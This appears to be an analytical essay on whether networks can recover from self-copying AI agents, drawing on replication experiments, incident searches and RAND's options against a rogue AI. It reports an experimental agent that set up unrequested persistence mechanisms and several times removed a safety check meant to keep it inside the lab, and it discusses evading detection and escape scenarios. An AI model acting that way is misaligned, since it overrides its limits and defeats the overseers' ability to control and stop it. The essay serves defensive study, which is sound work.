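None of these was an outbreak of self-copying AI. The 15 systems ran a program that Claude had uploaded, while Claude itself stayed on Anthropic's servers, where the company could stop it.

Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting records for an outside evaluator, and the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It had scoped its first search too narrowly even though it had written records of what its models had done. A firm that found someone else's agent on its network would start with much less information.

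### Attempts to remove the copies

None of the spreading experiments was designed to test removal. Air and colleagues stopped their chain once it had shown what they wanted to demonstrate. *AgentWorm* assumed its cleaning rates. Zhou and Freeman predict that a replicator, which they say does not exist yet, would be "challenging to shut down". They argue, reasonably, that a network of household devices has no central point to switch off.

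The closest thing to a removal test came from a run in which Guan and colleagues accidentally packaged the worm with a file of administrator passwords for the whole test network. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy by hand but missed one. That copy still had the passwords and sent them out again, and a second outbreak followed. The researchers left this run out of their main results.

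The researchers overlooked one copy of the worm despite their advantages over an ordinary response team. They had built the network, they had access to every machine, and the worm was not hiding. But a single run with a leaked master list of passwords is weak evidence of how often responders would miss a copy. In the survey's terms, the researchers had partly cleaned the network but had revoked nothing, and the outcome might have been very different if they had changed the passwords first.

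In two other runs, the agent took steps to keep its copy running. In one, it set a machine to restart the copy if anybody stopped it, and in the other, it created a scheduled job that kept relaunching the copy. Nobody had asked for this, and it earned the agent no credit in the experiment. Guan and colleagues think the agent inferred from its general aim that a copy should keep running. They removed both mechanisms when they noticed them. Responders are familiar with human intruders using scheduled jobs, but the agent added footholds its designers hadn't planned, so even a complete description of the worm as released would not have listed them.

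The agent also edited its own software. Several times it removed a check meant to prevent the worm from starting outside the laboratory, after the check had wrongly stopped a copy. The real barriers were outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not reach them, and they held. Because a copy might also have changed its own logs, Guan and colleagues used access they had set up beforehand to inspect every machine separately after each run, which few firms could do as thoroughly on an infected network.

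Guan and colleagues write that surviving copies can take back machines that defenders have cleaned. The accidental run supports this for cases where the old passwords still work, but the researchers did not measure it under other conditions. A proper trial would let the worm establish itself and then give responders only the tools and records a normal firm has. Some teams would only clean the machines, while others would also change the passwords and patch the flaws. The researchers could then leave a known number of copies running and count how many machines each team lost again.

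Such a trial is feasible, since Guan and colleagues intend to publish their test network and let approved researchers apply for access to the worm. It would still be easier for defenders than a real outbreak unless the researchers running it let the worm hide, which Guan and colleagues avoided for good reason.

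## Whether recovery means anything while copies survive elsewhere

Suppose the intruder in the surveyors' network had been a self-copying AI agent, and the August eviction removed every copy from the firm. Several thousand copies are still running on other people's computers. A sceptic could argue that the firm has not recovered:

1. One surviving copy can rebuild the rest.
2. Some copies run on machines that the defender cannot reach.
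3. The agent adapts, so closing one weakness does not keep it out.
4. The agent returns faster than the defender can clean.
5. Recovery that will be undone is not recovery.

If all five claims are true, nobody recovers until the last copy in the world is gone. But a copy in a stranger's television box matters to the surveyors only if it can get back into the firm, so the argument depends heavily on the claims about adaptation and speed. The last claim is about what "recovery" means, and no experiment can settle it.

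### Rebuilding from one copy

The copy that Guan and colleagues missed started a second outbreak, but it had the administrator passwords for the whole network. To start one, an ordinary surviving copy would need a working language model, machines it could break into, and enough time to break in before somebody removed it.

A simple model with invented figures shows how much removal time matters. Suppose each copy starts a new one every 10 days on average, and defenders remove each copy after an average of R days. If R is 10 or less, the copies eventually die out. If R is more than 10, a single copy and its descendants die out with probability 10/R, and otherwise they keep multiplying until they run short of targets. In that case, if n copies survive and each spreads and is removed independently of the others, they and all their descendants die out with probability (10/R)ⁿ.

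| Average time before removal | Chance that one copy rebuilds | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 0% | 0% |
| 15 days | 33% | 98% |
| 100 days | 90% | Almost 100% |

One copy can therefore rebuild the rest, though it probably won't if defenders are fairly quick. But defenders remove the conspicuous copies first, so the copies that survive a clean-up are mostly in places where nobody looks, like the load balancers Velvet Ant used. For those copies, R could be several years.

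The sceptic's claim understates the problem. Anyone who has kept the harness and prompt of an agent that uses an open-weight model can start it again, just as anyone can rebuild Mirai from its public source code. By the sceptic's standard, even global eradication might not count as recovery.

### Machines out of reach

The surveyors cannot clean a stranger's computer, but a government can do more. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about an AI that had spread worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. To describe how such an AI might spread, Vermeer cites an early analysis of "rogue replication" published in 2024 by METR, an AI-testing organisation. In this scenario, the AI copies itself over the internet to computers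 around the world and coordinates what the copies do.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres with a strong pulse, so Vermeer estimates that reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike.

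Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though still very harmful. Vermeer thinks the most practical target might be the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If all the servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could store the numerical addresses and keep using them. An AI would find it harder to evade cuts to physical connections, but these would be much harder to carry out because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important cables could disrupt most traffic, but other routes would remain.

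Even a successful shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI, as Vermeer puts it, and people would then have to organise the eradication without the internet.

Vermeer's last option is to use other AI systems against the copies. Some would compete with the copies for computing power, and others, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would enter infected machines and remove them. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, also suggests that people may need to release agents that act like white blood cells. Such systems could reach machines whose owners never clean them. But hunter/killer AI would have to be independent enough to beat the rogue AI and restrained enough to stay under human control, and Vermeer doubts that it can be both.

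The paper is good evidence that no government has a switch that would stop every copy. It is weaker evidence that scattered copies could never all be shut down, because Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and does not assess a long campaign by many countries acting together. But the botnet campaigns are discouraging, since only ten countries disinfected machines in the PlugX operation. Copies could also divide into groups that share no accounts or servers, so that finding one group would not expose the next.

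A better objection is that surviving copies may lack computing power. Vermeer notes that a rogue AI might have to scrounge for it among scattered devices, while its opponents could use whole data centres. Most machines that run a large model well belong to companies, which pay for the electricity and can see when their processors are busy. Old routers and television boxes are much less likely to attract attention, but they can run only small models, if any. So even if defenders fail to remove the last copies, they might keep them slow and fairly stupid. How long that lasts depends on how quickly small models improve.

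### Adapting to a closed door

An agent can exploit only weaknesses that exist. In a statement on 24 November about attackers who use AI agents, the NCSC said that nearly everything it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses those attackers exploited was new. The targets in Air and colleagues' experiment were vulnerable by design, and Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that the agent had performed a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks.

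*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, gives a reason to think that good defences would hold. It studies worms that encrypt or destroy data, and concludes that the main obstacle to making one is getting an "elite exploit". Such an exploit attacks widely used software, spreads without anyone clicking on anything, and lets the attacker run commands with high privileges. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that were leaked in April that year. The attacks followed in May and June, which suggests that other people could already do the rest of the work and lacked only the exploits.

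If exploits are scarce, persistence alone won't get an agent into a well-kept network. Suppose a particular model can't exploit any weakness at 70 per cent of firms, and each attempt on the other 30 per cent has a 1 per cent chance of success. After 300 independent attempts on each firm, the agent will have entered about 95 per cent of the weaker firms and none of the rest. Copies of one model can all miss the same weaknesses, just as repeated searches by one team can.

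The sceptic can answer that the obstacle is shrinking. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of security experts and forecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, to develop an elite exploit. The median expert answered 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at writing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now say that both forecasts "appear conservative". They don't think the threshold has been reached, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

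A more recent test also weakens the complaint about soft targets. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes Zero Energy, a simulated network the institute built with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, by routes the designers had not planned, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Only in April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on its simulation of a small, weakly defended company. On the day the institute published the new results, the NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

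The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. A self-copying agent also could not install these models on strangers' machines, because their weights stay on OpenAI's servers. If open-weight models catch up, these barriers will only have delayed the threat, but defenders can use the delay to fix their systems.

Defenders may also be wrong to rely on attackers needing elite exploits. WannaCry needed a superb exploit because it used the same method everywhere. Guan and colleagues' worm selected a different, ordinary weakness on each machine, and the surveyors' intruder needed only a false email and a carelessly kept text file. Fixing one weakness clearly would not keep an adaptive agent out of a firm like the surveyors'. Fixing nearly all of them would probably have stopped the attacks the NCSC had seen by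 November, but there is much less reason to expect it to stop the best models of December.

### Speed of return

How quickly an agent returns depends greatly on the target. Even Mirai, which cannot adapt, can retake a vulnerable household device within an hour, whereas Guan and colleagues' worm needed days to spread through its test network. Stronger models are faster. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy.

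Defenders need the network to stay clean between break-ins for much longer than they take to notice and clean up each one, but they don't have to clean faster than an agent can break in. If noticing and cleaning take two days and the agent then stays out for 60 days on average, the network is clean 97 per cent of the time. If the agent is back after two hours, that falls to 4 per cent.

Defenders should find it easy at present to notice a model copying itself. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Watkins thought that a model as powerful as Mythos would need too many resources to copy itself. According to Martin, the NCSC also finds that current attack tools are noisy and easy to detect.

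This objection is sound when the agent brings its model along, but the agent can rob the surveyors without doing so. A copy on somebody else's computer could send small commands to the firm's file server. The surveyors might then see only an odd remote login, much like the one their administrator noticed on 3 July. The NCSC also warns that future tools may be less noisy if their designers prioritise stealth.

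Defenders can speed up their work with AI. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, the NCSC says they can do a great deal with it, but cannot use it in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders' mistakes can do them more harm. If an agent crashes the wrong server in a hospital, a patient could die, whereas a criminal loses little from a similar mistake. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

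Developers could also let defenders use a new model before everybody else. The median respondents in Halstead and Righetti's survey thought that a four-month head start would reduce the risk from worms, but several respondents doubted that this was long enough. It might be too short for a surveying firm with an old server that its staff are afraid to restart.

On present evidence, agents can return to unpatched, unmonitored machines faster than defenders can clean them. This has not yet been tested on a well-run company network.

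### Human and copying intruders

Much of the sceptic's argument applies equally to human intruders. After each eviction, Dark Halo's members were safe outside the think tank's network and found new ways back in. Few responders would conclude that the think tank should have left them in its network.

If a criminal released a copying agent, the copies can keep running after the criminal's arrest, as Mozi kept running without its operators. If the agent escaped by accident, there is no one to prosecute, pay or threaten with sanctions. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior US officials and advised the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who was responsible, because that would shape the international response. Having no one to arrest makes less difference to an ordinary victim, since the police seldom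 arrest foreign spies either.

The agent's motive may differ more from the spy's. A spy returns to the surveyors to get their tenders. An agent that only needs machines to run on has no reason to prefer this firm to an easier one, so it could persist elsewhere for years but give up on any particular network after a few failures. Modest defences would work better against it than against the spy. An agent ordered to get those tenders would be worse than either, because it would share the spy's interest in the firm and could make far more attempts.

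Copies of the same model also have the same habits, which defenders may be able to exploit. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours, as Halstead and Righetti recount. An AI agent might have an equivalent, such as a kind of text that reliably confuses it. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, defenders can download that model and practise against it, which they can't do with a human spy. They can't count on a switch in the agent's ordinary software, because the agent might remove it. Guan and colleagues' agent removed a safety check from its own code several times. A quirk in the weights would be harder to remove, since retraining a model takes far more computing power than editing a file.

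Finally, copies can learn from one another. In the experiments they passed on passwords and notes, so a discovery at one firm could help an attack on the next within minutes. Human groups also share discoveries, but more slowly, and they sometimes withhold them to sell. Sharing is risky for the agent because defenders may detect the messages. Copies might also share a false password that the surveyors had planted as a decoy, and each attempt to use it would reveal another infected machine.

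### Two hospitals

A recovery can be real even if it is later undone. A patient who gets over influenza in January has recovered, even if they catch it again the next winter. Every repaired computer will also eventually fail or be compromised, so if any later reversal cancelled a recovery, nobody would ever recover from anything. Anyone who argues that a recovery doesn't count because it will be undone needs to say how soon the reversal has to come.

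Imagine two hospitals that lose their computer systems to a copying agent on the same day. The first rebuilds its systems, works normally for a month and then loses them again. The second decides that rebuilding is pointless and stays on paper.

| Sense of recovery | Hospital that restores service for a month | Hospital that never restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Yes, for a month | No |
| Trust | Yes, if the rebuild gave good reason for it | Only if it rebuilds systems and leaves them unused |
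| Safety | No | No |

The first hospital's work was valuable because it let doctors see scans and allergy records for a month. The second break-in does not retroactively harm the patients they treated during that time.

Whether the hospital was right to trust its systems depends on how the agent returned. If a copy outside the hospital found a new flaw on the thirtieth day, the trust was justified until then. If a copy had been sitting on a backup server throughout, the trust was mistaken from the first day, even if the hospital had good reasons for it. The hospital would have run on compromised systems for a month, and its patients' records may have been leaking the whole time. The sceptic treats these cases as the same because he or she considers only how the month ended.

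Neither hospital is safe again. The agent cannot attack records that exist only on paper, but the second hospital has avoided the threat by giving up its systems and will face it again if it reconnects them.

A hospital deciding whether to rebuild can compare what it expects to gain with what it expects to lose. Let v be the value of a day of restored service, U the expected number of days before the agent returns, C the cost of the rebuild and L the extra harm that another break-in would do. Rebuilding is worthwhile if

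v × U > C + L.

Suppose v is $500,000, C is $4 million and L is $6 million. The hospital then needs 20 days of service to justify the rebuild. Some of the work, such as new administrator arrangements or a tested set of offline backups, also lasts beyond the first return, so the next rebuild may cost less.

The sceptic could object that L is far too low. Staff who have gone back to computers may have put away the paper forms, and a sudden failure during a busy night could be more dangerous than steady work on paper. The objection is serious for any organisation that people's lives depend on. It supports keeping the paper procedures ready and restoring the least dangerous services first, but not leaving everything switched off, unless the hospital expects the agent back very soon.

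Safety might also be possible while copies survive, if the copies can no longer do harm. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses this approach and quotes a different RAND paper, which expresses optimism that engineers can "design practical safeguards" for critical infrastructure even against a superintelligent AI. This is compatible with Vermeer's pessimism, because protecting a hospital is a much smaller task than removing an AI from the world. Such safeguards are still hoped for rather than demonstrated. A scanner that works without a network connection is a modest version of the same idea, though Velvet Ant reportedly got into networks that had no direct connection to the internet.

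The sceptic would be right in practice if the agent came back within hours of every restoration. The hospital would be spending $4 million for an afternoon of service and exposing its patients' records again each time. It would do better to keep working on paper until it could restore its systems in a form the agent could not quickly enter.
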